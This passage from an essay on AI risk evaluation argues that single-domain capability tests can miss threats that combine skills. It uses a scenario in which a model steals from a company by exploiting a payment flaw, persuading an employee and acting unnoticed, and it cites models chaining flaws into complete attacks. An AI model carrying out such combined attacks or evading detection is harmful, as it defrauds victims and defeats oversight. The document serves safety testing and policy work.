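A list of separate tests can also miss a threat that depends on several skills. Suppose a criminal wants a model to steal money from a company. The model has to find a flaw in the payment system, persuade an employee to approve a login, and order its actions so that nobody notices in time. If it succeeds at each part 80% of the time, and the parts are independent, it completes the theft about 51% of the time. A developer who sets the alarm threshold at 90% in each domain would get no alarm from any of the three tests.

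Repeated attempts make this worse. If each of the three parts succeeds only 50% of the time, the whole plan works 12.5% of the time, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of 20 separate attempts would succeed. That chance would be lower if all the attempts had the same target, because failed attempts might alert the victims.

People can also supply the skills a model lacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. A persuasive criminal who can't program could get an exploit the same way, even from a model with no social skills.

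The combination of partial skills was also Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues explain that the model could turn flaws into small building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic's policy applies similar reasoning in its threshold for misaligned systems, which requires extensive access to sensitive assets but only "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

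Correlations between domains make a low score in one more reassuring about the others, but they also make it more likely that a model is moderately good at all of them. If three skills are independent, about 3% of models are at least half a standard deviation above average in all three. If each pair correlates at 0.68, the share is about 15%.

A model that has all the skills a task requires may still be unable to combine them, and testers can find out only by setting the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute does this for hacking with simulated networks, in which a model must find and carry out a complete chain of attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these networks, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while all the other models failed every time.

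The simulated networks used in cybersecurity tests contain machines, services and security flaws but no people, so they test a model's technical skill and planning together but not its ability to persuade. Adding simulated employees would bring in social skill. Testers cannot try every combination of skills, since even ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. They need to start from plausible attacks and work out which skills each one requires.

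### Choosing what to test

On the general-ability view, the best response is for developers to test in many more domains whenever a new model is much stronger overall, including domains where no earlier model was dangerous. This could catch skills that nobody intended to create.

When early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use the model widely. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy ties this rule to weapons, misalignment and automated research. If capabilities are general, a large jump should also prompt tests of persuasion and other skills outside those areas.

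The earlier calculation shows that lowering such a trigger catches more dangerous models but requires more testing. Suppose developers test persuasion only in models that score at least one standard deviation above average in another domain. They would test 16% of models and, with a correlation of 0.68, catch about 66% of those that are dangerous at persuasion. Testing every model above the average would mean testing half of all models and catching about 96% of the dangerous ones. With no correlation, the two rules would catch only 16% and 50%, the same as testing equal numbers of models at random.

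A trigger based on the average past model would go off for nearly every new model from a leading company. A more practical rule would compare each model with the company's previous one and widen the tests in proportion to the increase in the general score. That score would also have to include social and strategic tasks, because an index made mostly of technical benchmarks might not rise if a model improved only at dealing with people.

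If capabilities are separate, developers should test every domain in which a model could do serious harm, whatever it scores in other domains. This would fill the testing gaps in persuasion and strategy, and it would protect against a specialised model with a low general score. But it would be expensive, because a realistic persuasion test may need hundreds of people and several weeks. Developers also cannot test domains they have not thought of.

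On the joint-growth view, correlations between capabilities may last only as long as developers' priorities do, which is a reason to look at what developers train for. An inspector would ask which reinforcement-learning environments the company used, how much it spent on each, and which benchmarks it was trying to improve. For Mythos Preview, this could show whether the training included attacks. Inspection could also warn testers of a skill before it appears, whereas a test can detect it only afterwards.

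Few outsiders can carry out an inspection like this. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove details of its training methods from public risk reports, but it would give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. Full review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. Reviewers would also learn little from training records about skills that a model picked up from web text or through transfer.

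Testing triggered by a jump in overall capability and testing guided by training records miss different problems, so a developer could use both without waiting for researchers to agree on how capabilities are related. The developer would use the overall jump to decide how widely to test, and the training records to decide where to test hardest. Testing would then be most expensive for models with a large overall jump or an unusual training plan.

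### Why tests in single domains remain useful

Domain tests are still useful, because a positive result needs no inference from one domain to another. If a model breaks into a well-protected system, developers know it has that capability. The difficulties above concern what developers can conclude when a model fails.

OpenAI's model Astra shows how a domain test can lead to action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that new evaluations showed large advances in both programming and hacking, and that the company could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. OpenAI gave the public this warning before it had proof. On 1 September 2026, after further tests, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

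The case also exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A general index could have shown that Astra was unusually strong, but not that OpenAI should use that computing to detect attacks rather than to block questions about viruses.

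Detailed tests can also separate skills that a broad label groups together. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding software flaws and exploiting them. This matters to defenders because a model that is good only at finding flaws helps them repair software, while one that also writes exploits leaves them less time to do it. Cheng and colleagues argue that misjudging models has worse consequences as they become more capable, so developers need precise and comprehensive profiles of what each model can do.
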